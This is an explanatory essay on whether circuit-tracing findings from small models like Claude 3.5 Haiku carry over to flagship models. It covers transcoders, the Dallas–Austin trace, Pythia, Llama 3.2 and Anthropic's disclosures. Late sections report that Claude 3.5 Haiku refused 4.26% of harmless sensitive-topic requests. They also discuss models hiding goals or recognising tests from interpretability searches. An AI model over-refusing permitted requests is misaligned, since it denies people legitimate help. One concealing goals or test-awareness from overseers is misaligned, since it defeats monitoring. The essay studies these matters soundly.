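# Tracing small members of a model family as a proxy for flagship models

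## How circuit tracing works and why a small model was traced

AI developers usually release language models in families, with several sizes under one name. Anthropic sells its Claude models as Haiku (small, fast and cheap), Sonnet and Opus. Alibaba's Qwen-3 family runs from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The largest or most capable member is called the flagship, and the smaller ones are its small siblings.

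The most detailed published maps of how a production model computes its answers are of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model in the Claude family. Anthropic released the model in October 2024 and published the maps in March 2025. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, presents most of the findings as facts about "Claude" without mentioning the model's size. Reading them that way means inferring that a mechanism found in the small model also exists in the flagship. How far this proxy argument holds depends partly on what the maps are and how much of a model they cover.

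Circuit tracing is the method used to make the maps. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to describe in human terms the steps a neural network takes to turn an input into an output.

### Features and superposition

Modern language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a probability for every token that could come next. The text passes through a stack of layers, each made up of attention and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so what the model computed at the word "Dallas" can reach the end of the sentence. The MLP works on one position at a time and consists of many neurons, simple units that each sum their inputs and respond if the sum is high enough. Both parts add their results to the residual stream, a running list of numbers at each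 position from which every later layer takes its input. The length of that list is the model's width.

The neurons in such a network are hard to interpret individually because a single neuron often activates on several kinds of text with no evident connection. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, attribute this in part to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons.

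Researchers therefore look for better units, called features. A feature is a direction or unit in the model's internal activity that responds to one recognisable concept, such as the state of Texas. To find features, researchers train a second, simpler network on recordings of the model's activity, with a penalty that allows only a few features to be active at once. These features together form a dictionary. A sparse autoencoder breaks down the activity at a single point in the model into a sum of features. This shows what the model represents there, but not how one feature brings about another. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP's output from its input, using features as the intermediate step. Researchers can then calculate one feature's influence on the next with simple arithmetic, without untangling the neurons in between.

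### Training the replacement

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built their method on a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. A CLT has a set of features for each layer of the model. Each feature reads from the residual stream at its own layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activations $a^{\ell}$ of that layer's features are

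$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

The encoder matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ has one row for each feature. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and lets larger values through unchanged. The CLT then reconstructs the MLP output at layer $\ell$ by adding up what the features at that layer and every earlier layer contribute to it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

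The decoder matrix $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ contains the vector that each feature of layer $\ell'$ adds at layer $\ell$. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the true MLP output, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty that grows as more features become active.

The cross-layer design makes the maps much shorter. Models tend to amplify the same signal over many layers, and per-layer transcoders find a new copy of the feature at each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they gave a seven-step chain entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder combined them all into features at the first layer.

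Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on two models. One was an 18-layer research model that had only been through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The other was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model that was harder to imitate. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features and left a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features but left an error of 21.7%, with 235 active per token.

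Replacing all the MLPs with the CLT produces a replacement model, a copy of the original in which features replace neurons. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases, on a test set from which the researchers had removed the easy predictions. That is remarkable for so drastic a substitution, but too low to explain any particular answer with confidence, because small errors compound from layer to layer.

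### Tracing one prompt

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and Haiku completed it with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. Both routes produce the same output, so the output alone doesn't show which one the model used.

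To trace the prompt, the researchers first make the replacement model match the original on that one input. At every layer and position, they add an error term, the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction. They also record the attention patterns (which positions each head drew on, and how strongly) and the scaling factors that the model applies between layers, and hold both fixed. The result is the local replacement model. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, a reimplementation by the interpretability company Goodfire, also distinguishes this version from the full replacement model, which runs on the CLT's reconstructions alone. On the Dallas prompt, the local version gives exactly Haiku's output. The construction guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach the output by the same route.

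With those parts frozen, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source on this prompt. The factor $w_{s \to t}$ covers every direct route between the two. It takes the vectors that $s$ writes, carries them along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads, and measures how well they line up with the encoder vector of $t$. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its input before the threshold. If a "Texas" feature is active, its edges therefore show how much of that activity came from "Dallas" features, how much from other features and how much from error terms. The error terms themselves have no incoming edges and no interpretation.

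All of this together is an attribution graph for the prompt, with nodes for the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the candidate outputs. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute values of the edge weights and scales them so that the inputs to each node sum to one, which gives a matrix $A$. It then adds up the influence along paths of every length,

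$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

and keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence on the output. The number of nodes falls about tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold. What remains can still run to hundreds of nodes, and the researchers group related features by hand into "supernodes" with labels such as "Texas" or "say a capital".

For the Dallas prompt, the simplified graph contains the two-step route. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and the "Texas" and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut, a set of direct positive connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass Texas. Haiku therefore both reasons in steps and recalls an association on this prompt.

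A graph describes the local replacement model, so any conclusion about Haiku drawn from it is a hypothesis until someone tests it on Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested these hypotheses by clamping each group of features in Haiku to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and Haiku then gave other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with words that were not capitals.

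In a more telling test, the researchers collected the features for California from a parallel prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California" in the Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce that answer. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention, all of them cases where the substitute was not a US state.

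Such tests are weaker evidence than they first appear. While the researchers apply a change over a range of layers, they hold the MLP outputs in that range at values computed in advance, so the graph's predictions about direct effects there come true almost automatically. The effects on later layers are more informative, especially the effect on the final output, which Lindsey and colleagues treat as the most important source of validation. By that standard, the Sacramento result is good evidence. In a broader test over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence that a graph assigned to one feature over another and the measured effect of ablating (silencing) the first feature. But when they disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, the two agreed reasonably well one layer later and differed greatly after many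 layers.

The Dallas result has also appeared outside Claude. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a trace of a near-identical prompt on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, in a joint 2025 report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. The trace showed "Texas" features followed by "say Austin" features, again with a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

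### What the graphs leave out

The Dallas prompt was one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the cases that worked, and they acknowledge that this selection is biased towards what the tools can detect. They present the case studies, including one on how the model plans rhymes in advance, as "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts in one model. They suspect that the same mechanisms operate more widely but do not guarantee it, even for other prompts in Haiku, so applying the findings to Opus requires a separate argument.

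Frozen attention accounts for some of the failures. The graph includes the information that attention heads carried from one position to another, but not why the heads attended where they did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph attributes the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the correct option. It leaves out the interesting part, how the model picked out that option, because that happens in the attention patterns. The researchers froze attention deliberately, since the linear arithmetic only works if attention stays fixed.

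Error terms can also hide much of the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, which Haiku refused, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers could not find where the refusal originated. By default, the graphs show only active features, so they also leave out features that are inactive because other features suppress them.

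Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the word comes next, and features became narrower as the dictionary grew. Grouping features by hand works around this for a single prompt. The problem is harder to handle when comparing models, because a difference between two sets of features may come from the dictionaries rather than the models.

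A CLT can also replace a deep circuit of several steps with a sum of shallow ones that give the same output. In a toy network with a known two-step algorithm, a trained CLT reproduced every output but skipped the intermediate step. The sparsity penalty encouraged this because a feature that is already active can write to more layers with almost no added penalty. This makes the "Texas" step in the Dallas graph more credible than the shortcut. The step appeared despite this bias and passed the swap test, whereas the direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin" are what a collapsed circuit would produce.

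Circuit tracing is also limited by human effort. Anthropic estimated that understanding the circuits takes a few hours per prompt, even when the prompt is only tens of words long.

### The choice of Haiku and the cost of a larger model

Ameisen and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues, and Anthropic's summary give no reason for choosing Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues only describe it as Anthropic's "lightweight production model". The 18-layer model served mainly to develop the method and as a point of comparison, for instance on how many features respond to the same content in different languages. A plausible reason for stopping at Haiku is that a CLT requires more compute as the model under study gets larger, but this is an inference.

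Most of that expense lies in the decoders. A feature at layer $\ell$ of a model with $L$ layers needs a separate decoder vector for each layer from $\ell$ up to $L$, which makes $L - \ell + 1$ vectors. Each vector is as long as the model is wide. With $n$ features per layer and width $d$, the total number of decoder parameters is

$$n \cdot d \cdot \frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

For a hypothetical model with 30 layers, a width of 3,000, and a CLT with one million features per layer, the sum over layers is 465 and the CLT has about 1.4 trillion decoder parameters. Per-layer transcoders with the same number of features would have 90 billion. Doubling both the depth and the width raises the sum over layers to 1,830 and the CLT's decoder parameters to about 11 trillion, nearly eight times as many, with the same number of features per layer. Anthropic has not published the layer counts of its Claude models,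 so nobody outside the company can calculate the real figures for Haiku and Opus.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features on the open 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take roughly 210 hours on one H100, a standard data-centre chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features, they estimate 3,844 hours, about eighteen times the compute for a model four and a half times the size. The second estimate also assumes two and a half times as many features and three times as much training text, which together explain a factor of 7.5. The remaining factor of about 2.4 reflects the larger model's greater depth and width.

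In *CLT-Forge*, which presents an open-source library for this kind of work, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report training a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model from Meta. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 chip-hours. The model has a width of 2,048, so the formula gives the CLT about 18 billion decoder parameters, while the model itself has little more than one billion. The recordings of the model's activity needed about 20 terabytes before compression. Draye and colleagues believe theirs was the first open-source implementation to train CLTs on a model of even that size, but they still describe CLTs as resource-intensive to train and analyse.

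A flagship would probably need a larger dictionary as well, since it represents more concepts, and reconstruction error falls slowly as the dictionary grows. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a study of a CLT variant that fixes the number of active features in advance, doubling the dictionary lowers the error by only about 11%. If that rate held far beyond the sizes tested, halving the error would take a dictionary about 75 times as large.

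Tracing a flagship is still possible. The 3,844 hours for the larger Gemma model come to about 20 days on a single eight-chip server, a small expense for a company that trains frontier models. Ameisen and colleagues note that software that handles only the active features could cut the arithmetic by a factor of up to half the number of layers. They also expect per-layer transcoders, and even raw neurons, to give useful graphs if a CLT is too much work. Anthropic later computed attribution graphs on a flagship, Claude Opus 4.6, despite the expense.

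## The argument from a small model to a large one, and whether siblings share their training

Most flagship models have no published traces, so a claim about how one of them reaches an answer usually starts from a trace of a smaller model. On the Dallas prompt, Haiku reached "Austin" partly by way of "Texas". A reader who concludes that an Opus model does the same relies on four premises:

1. Siblings share their data and training recipe, and differ mainly in size.
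2. Shared training produces shared features and circuits.
3. The flagship performs the behaviour in the same way as the small model, and not by a mechanism that only the flagship has room for.
4. The tracing tool and the intervention tests mean the same thing in both models.

Shared training makes Haiku a better stand-in for Opus than another company's small model. If Haiku and Opus learned from different text or by different procedures, an inference from Haiku to Opus is little safer than one from Haiku to Gemini.

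Even if the small model and the flagship share a circuit, the flagship may not use it to answer a given prompt. A larger model has more parameters in which to store facts, so it could have memorised "Austin" as the answer to this particular question and still have "Texas" features that it uses for other questions. Finding those features would not show that the model uses them to complete this prompt.

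The premise about tools is easy to overlook. If the flagship's dictionary splits "Texas" into a dozen narrower features, as larger dictionaries tend to do, suppressing one of them would barely change the answer, even if the mechanism were the same as Haiku's. Conversely, a CLT tends to replace deep circuits with shallow sums, and if it did so in both models, two different mechanisms could produce similar graphs.

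If a reader gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is $0.8^4$, or about 41%. The conclusion is at least that likely, since Opus might also go through Texas for reasons unrelated to shared training. The Gemma-2-2B trace supports this possibility because it shows the same route in a model that Google trained on its own data. Some tasks may push any competent model towards the same solution. But Gemma-2-2B is also a small model, so its trace is no evidence about what happens as models grow.

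### Presence, completeness and absence

People draw three different conclusions about a flagship from a trace of its small sibling, and each needs more evidence than the one before. To distinguish them, let $T$ be the set of mechanisms that researchers have found for one behaviour in the small model, $S$ the full set that the small model uses for it, and $F$ the full set that the flagship uses. Researchers know $T$ but not $S$, which is probably larger.

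Presence is the claim that the flagship also has a mechanism $m$ found in the small model, or $m \in F$. One good intervention experiment on the flagship could confirm this claim, which holds even if the flagship also reaches the answer in other ways. In the Dallas example, presence means only that an Opus model has the route through Texas and uses it.

Completeness is the claim that nothing else in the flagship does the same job, including mechanisms nobody has described, or $F \subseteq T$. It would require the trace of the small model to be complete, which is doubtful for Haiku, given the error terms and the frozen attention. It would also require the flagship's extra capacity to have added no new route. Anyone who wants to switch a behaviour off needs completeness, because suppressing "Texas" may change nothing if the flagship has another path to "Austin".

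Absence is the claim that the flagship lacks whatever the small model lacks. It requires $F \subseteq S$ for every behaviour, including those that nobody has traced. Failing to find a mechanism in Haiku shows only that it is outside $T$, and circuit tracing gives little insight on most prompts. Even if Haiku were proven to lack the mechanism, the flagship might still have it, because developers build the flagship to do things the small model can't.

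If nobody found features in Haiku for recognising that a conversation is a test, that would be weak evidence about Haiku and almost none about Opus. Yet inferring that a large model lacks something because nobody found it in a small one is the kind of inference a developer would most like to make, since showing that a flagship has no hidden goal would take much less work if searching its small sibling were enough.

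### What counts as the same mechanism

All three conclusions depend on what "the same mechanism" means, and there are at least four standards.

The most literal version of the argument is that the flagship has the same parts as the small model at matching depths. If Haiku's "Texas" features appear a third of the way up its layers, the flagship's should appear at about the same relative depth, and corresponding attention heads should carry the information from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence.

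A small model and a flagship use the same algorithm if they take the same steps, even if different components carry them out. For example, the flagship would need to work out which state contains Dallas and then find that state's capital.

"Same features" means that the flagship's dictionary contains features for Texas, capitals and saying "Austin", and that these features are active on this prompt.

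If the flagship responds to interventions as Haiku did, replacing its "Texas" features with "California" features should produce "Sacramento", and suppressing its "say a capital" features should produce words that are not capitals.

A flagship could meet one of these standards and fail another. If it had memorised the answer, it could have all the same features but a different algorithm. It could run the same algorithm without the same features if it represented the state through a blend of features for region, history and neighbouring cities, none of which an investigator would label "Texas". And a flagship with the same algorithm plus a strong shortcut from Dallas to Austin could fail the suppression test completely.

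The standard that matters depends on the use. A monitor that reads a feature needs that feature to exist in both models. Someone who wants to edit the flagship needs it to respond to interventions as the small model does, and someone who wants to predict its answers about other cities needs only the same algorithm in both. Matching parts would mainly save labour by showing researchers where to look in the flagship.

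In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks more generally what a finding about one model implies for others. Trott describes a model as $m_{A,\theta,D}$, where $A$ is its architecture, $\theta$ its initial parameters and $D$ its training data. In these terms, the small and large models in the proxy argument differ in $A$ and $\theta$, and the argument assumes that they share $D$.

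Trott borrows a method from neuroscience, where researchers use several kinds of evidence to match cell types across animals whose nervous systems vary. Trott proposes five axes along which two circuits may correspond: function, position, development, relation and configuration. Circuits correspond in function if their components meet the same functional definition, wherever they sit. They correspond in position if the components sit in the same place, either in absolute terms (layer 3) or relative ones (the middle layers). The other three axes compare when the components form during training, how they connect to other components, and whether they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

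Trott's position axis corresponds to the standard of matching parts. The algorithm standard combines function and relation, because the Dallas route is defined by what the "Texas" features do, what feeds them and what they feed. The shared-features standard falls somewhere between function and configuration. Development has no counterpart among the four standards, and outsiders can't check it for Claude because that requires saved copies of a model from different points in its training. Intervention is better understood as the way to establish function, and Trott's scheme has no separate axis for it. Trott regards function as probably the only axis strictly necessary for calling two circuits the same.

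Trott also suggests that mechanisms are most likely to generalise if they work directly on sequences of tokens and have an obvious use in predicting the next one. Trott's example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. The Dallas circuit is less promising by this test, because "Texas" and "say a capital" are human concepts and researchers assembled those groups of features by hand.

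Another objection is that none of this is necessary, because researchers could automate tracing and apply it to every model they care about. Trott reasonably replies that they would still need a vocabulary for describing how the models differ. For the proxy argument, though, the objection is stronger than the reply, because a good direct trace of the flagship makes the inference from its small sibling redundant. The inference matters because direct traces are scarce, and because interpretability is far less work if lessons from one model apply to others. Olah and colleagues (2020), whom Trott quotes, wrote that if mechanisms were mostly not universal, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

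### Pythia, a nearly controlled family

Pythia, a model family from the research group EleutherAI, comes closest to satisfying the premise that siblings share their training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. Every model processed about 300 billion tokens in the same order. The researchers published 154 checkpoints (saved copies) of each model and tools to reconstruct which text it had processed by each checkpoint.

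Biderman and colleagues put consistency ahead of performance. All eight models used batches of about 2 million tokens, although the standard advice was to use smaller batches for small models. They also all ran attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, a layout that designers generally avoided below 6 billion parameters. In the first version of the suite, three of the sizes used larger batches, and the two largest used a learning rate that fell to zero. Biderman and colleagues retrained everything to remove these differences, which doubled the compute to about 544,000 hours on A100 chips.

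Some differences besides size remain:

| Model | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 0.00100 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 0.00060 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 0.00030 |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 0.00030 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 0.00020 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 0.00016 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 0.00012 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 0.00012 |

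The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and in Pythia its peak falls more than eightfold from the smallest model, 70M, to the largest, 12B. A difference between these two models could therefore come from the learning rate as well as from size. Pythia shows the effect of scaling a model up as developers do in practice, adjusting settings along the way, rather than the effect of parameter count alone.

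Models of different sizes can also have different proportions. The 1B model is shallower than the 410M model, with 16 layers instead of 24, and has half as many heads per layer, each four times as wide. Matching depth between the two has to mean relative depth, so that layer 12 of the smaller model corresponds to layer 8 of the larger. The 1B model also used a different number format. According to a copy of EleutherAI's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the team trained all the other sizes in fp16 but used bf16 for this one, because its error had jumped irrecoverably late in training. The bf16 format covers a wider range of magnitudes with less precision. This difference probably matters less than the learning rate, but because the 1B model is in the middle of the size range, its effect could be mistaken for an effect of scale.

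Biderman and colleagues trained each model only once because they estimated that 25 random seeds would cost about $10 million, so two sizes could differ by chance. EleutherAI later added PolyPythias, which the *pythia-160m-seed1* model page describes as 45 further runs, with nine seeds at each of five sizes. Researchers can use these runs to test whether siblings of different sizes differ more than retrained copies of one size.

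Trott did this for one simple component, the 1-back head, an attention head that attends mainly to the token just before the current one. For each head and sentence, Trott measured the head's average attention to the preceding token, leaving out the first token because it has no predecessor. Trott ran nine seeds each of the 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M models on ten English stories, using checkpoints mostly from the first 1,000 training steps.

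The heads appeared at about the same time in all the models, around step 1,000, or after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more sharply, and their strongest heads were more specialised. The average correlation between two models' growth curves was 0.99 for seeds of the same size and 0.95 across sizes. The 0.95 is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because any two curves that start flat and then rise once will correlate strongly. An earlier study of whole circuits in Pythia, which Trott cites, also found similar timing across sizes.

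Location was much less consistent. In the 14M model, the head formed in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others, and its location varied even more across model sizes. Matching location is the strictest standard of sameness, and even models with the same data and number of parameters can fail it, so there's little reason to hold a flagship to it. Trott identified these heads by their attention patterns and did not test what they contribute to the output, so the results don't show whether the models would respond alike to an intervention.

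Pythia also shows that the same data can affect siblings differently, even when their training is almost identical. Biderman and colleagues examined how accuracy on certain tasks varied with how often the relevant terms appeared in the training text. After about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, a correlation appeared in the models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, but it was largely absent from the smaller ones.

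### Small models cut from large ones

Models that share a family name were not necessarily trained side by side. Meta reports in *Llama 3.2* (2024) that it made its 1B and 3B models from larger ones. It started with Llama 3.1 8B and applied structured pruning, which removes whole parts of a network and adjusts what is left. It then used knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to match the outputs of a bigger one. The training targets for each token included the scores that Llama 3.1 8B and 70B assigned to the possible next tokens. NVIDIA's copy of the model card lists up to 9 trillion tokens of pretraining data. Llama-3.2-1B, on which Draye and colleagues trained their CLT, therefore descends from a larger Llama model.

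Pruning leaves pieces of the parent model in the child, which makes it reasonable, unusually, to expect the two to share some parts. Distillation gives a weaker reason to expect this, because it trains the child to match the parent's outputs, and a model can produce the same output through a different computation, which is why circuit tracing is needed in the first place. Long training after pruning could also rewrite whatever the child inherited.

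Finding a mechanism in a model made this way is probably stronger evidence that the larger model has it too than if the two had been trained separately, because the mechanism has a good chance of having come from the parent. However, the child may have developed it as a substitute for something that Meta removed. Not finding a mechanism in the 1B model is weaker evidence that the parent lacks it than it would be with separate training, because Meta may have cut it out.

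According to Meta, the 1B model's weights came from the Llama 3.1 8B model, and its training targets came from the 8B and 70B models. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, supplied neither. The parts that the 1B model inherited therefore support inferences about the 8B model but not about the flagship. Any experiment that predicts one Llama model's circuit from another's has to take this ancestry into account.

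The larger members of Llama 3.2 have a different history. Meta built the 11B and 90B vision models by attaching image-processing layers to Llama 3.1 text models, and kept the language parameters unchanged while training those layers. Comparing the 1B and 90B models therefore means comparing a pruned and distilled network with an older text model that has added vision, even though both carry the same version number. According to Meta, NVIDIA researchers also used pruning and distillation to make a 4B model from Llama 3.1 8B instead of training one from scratch.

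### What Anthropic discloses about Claude

For Claude, the premise about shared training is mostly uncheckable from outside, and for the model that Anthropic traced it is partly false.

Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) introduced Haiku, Sonnet and Opus together as one generation. Anthropic released the next generation in stages. Its *Model Card Addendum* of October 2024, which covers Claude 3.5 Haiku and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lists a knowledge cutoff of July 2024 for Haiku and April 2024 for Sonnet. So even these two siblings were not trained on identical data, though Anthropic announced them in the same document.

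Anthropic never released an Opus model in the same generation as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Willison (2024) found that Anthropic's models page listed both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Opus as due "later this year" on October 8, 2024, but no longer listed Opus by October 22. In a Bloomberg report that Willison quotes, an Anthropic spokesperson attributed the removal to a marketing decision to show only available and benchmarked models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company still planned to release the model but gave no date, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. The model was still unreleased in July 2026, according to *Everything we know* (2024), a page that the software vendor PromptLayer has since updated.

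This leaves two candidates for "the flagship" in any inference from the Haiku traces, one of which is the older Claude 3 Opus. In Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 40.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, while Claude 3 Opus solved 22.2%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Haiku scored 41.6% and Opus 50.4%. If the two models differed mainly in size, the larger one should have scored higher on both tests, so something else in the training had changed a lot between the generations.

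The other candidate is Claude Opus 4 or one of its successors. Unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, all of these have an extended thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The flagship for which Anthropic did compute attribution graphs, Opus 4.6, is in this group. Anthropic's list of system cards includes Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but the nearest Haiku is 4.5.

The 4.5 generation did include all three sizes and allows the closest comparison. Anthropic's *System Cards* for Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) describe the training data in nearly the same words. Both models learned from public web pages, non-public data from third parties, material from paid contractors, conversations of users who opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself. The web data ran to February 2025 for Haiku and May 2025 for Opus.

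The matching descriptions are only weak evidence of a common pipeline because they are so general. The training sections of the two cards give no token counts, no mixture proportions, and no indication of whether Haiku was trained from scratch or distilled from a larger model. "Data we generated internally" could include outputs from a bigger Claude model. Outsiders could not tell if it did, and in that case Haiku 4.5 would resemble Llama-3.2-1B more than it resembles a small Pythia model.

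By 2026, model names had also become a poorer guide to size. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two products with the same weights and different safeguards, and a September card describes the same arrangement for version 5.1. Opus was no longer the top of the range, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rates it as no more capable overall than Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. Without this information, the claim that Anthropic's models differ "mainly in size" is an assumption.

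### Post-training

After pretraining, developers put a model through post-training, which teaches it to act as an assistant. Siblings can diverge most at this stage. A developer can pretrain every size on the same text but still make many smaller post-training choices separately for each product, such as which behaviours to reward and for how long.

Anthropic says it trained Haiku 4.5 to track how much of its context window (the text it can take in at once) it has used, so that it wouldn't give up early on long tasks. Anthropic also reports that snapshots of Opus 4.5 from different points in training had different strengths, with some better on tests related to biological or chemical weapons and others on cybersecurity or autonomous work. If snapshots of one model vary like this, two siblings could easily vary more.

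Developers also make siblings differ on purpose. Claude Opus 5 is weaker at offensive cybersecurity than Anthropic's strongest models. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes this partly to Anthropic avoiding the relevant training. A trace that found no hacking-related mechanism in Opus 5 would therefore be poor evidence about whether Mythos 5 has one.

Behavioural tests give a rough idea of how much siblings differ after post-training. Anthropic gave several models pairs of prompts asking for arguments on opposite sides of a political issue, and counted how often the two answers differed substantially in length, tone or willingness to engage. In standard mode, the rate was 5.3% for both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which were released within weeks of each other. When Anthropic also included extended thinking, the rate rose to 10% for Haiku and fell to 3.3% for Sonnet.

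The gap between generations was much wider. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed substantial asymmetry 38.7% of the time. It also refused 4.26% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, such as a question about which warning signs of radicalisation parents should look for. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 each refused 0.02%, and Opus 4.1 refused 0.08%. In refusal rate, Haiku 4.5 is far closer to its larger contemporaries than to the earlier Haiku.

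The same mechanism with a different threshold could produce these differences in behaviour. Still, they suggest that the proxy argument is stronger for some of the Haiku traces than for others. Completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" is next-word prediction, which every sibling is trained on throughout pretraining. Refusal comes largely from post-training, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals were unlike those of every later model in the comparison.

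## Whether larger models have more abstract features

Models in the same family can represent the same training text differently. Lindsey and colleagues argue that features become more general as models grow. If so, a flagship might use one feature where Haiku uses several.

Here, a feature is more abstract if it represents the same concept across a wider range of inputs. A feature that is active on the English "small", the French "petit" and the Chinese "小" is more abstract than one that is active only on the English word. Translation is a convenient test because it replaces almost every token in a text but keeps nearly the same meaning.

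### Overlap between translations

Lindsey and colleagues first traced Haiku on prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, features for smallness and oppositeness led to features for largeness, while a separate group tracked the language of the text and steered Haiku towards the right word. Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts.

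To check that these features had the same function in each language, the researchers replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt. Haiku then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. The swap took effect at a similar strength in all three languages, about four times the features' normal activity. However, the shared "say large" features promoted English words more strongly, and the other languages relied more on an extra, language-specific step.

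One prompt says little about how common such sharing is, so the researchers ran a broader test. They collected paragraphs on varied topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. For each paragraph, pair of languages and layer, they then computed the intersection over union. If $A$ is the set of features active on one version and $B$ the set active on the other, the score is

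$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose 80 features are active on the French version and 100 on the English one, with 60 active on both. The union has $80 + 100 - 60 = 120$ features, so the score is $60/120 = 0.5$. The score ranges from 0, when the sets share no features, to 1, when they are identical.

Some features are active on almost any prose, so even a French paragraph about volcanoes and an English one about tax law will share a few. The researchers therefore computed the same score for unrelated paragraphs in each pair of languages. Only the part of the translation score above this baseline is evidence of shared meaning.

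Feature overlap between languages was low in the first and last layers and highest in the middle. The usual explanation is that early layers assemble tokens into concepts and late layers turn concepts back into the words of a particular language. Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, and the increase was largest for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. These pairs are the most informative because Chinese doesn't share spellings with English or French, while English and French share many, so a feature tied to a string of letters can be active on both. Anthropic's summary reports that Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion" of its features between languages as the smaller model does, but doesn't specify a layer or a pair of languages.

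The comparison covers only a smaller research model and Haiku, which is itself the small model in the proxy argument. Extending the trend to Opus therefore means extrapolating from two points.

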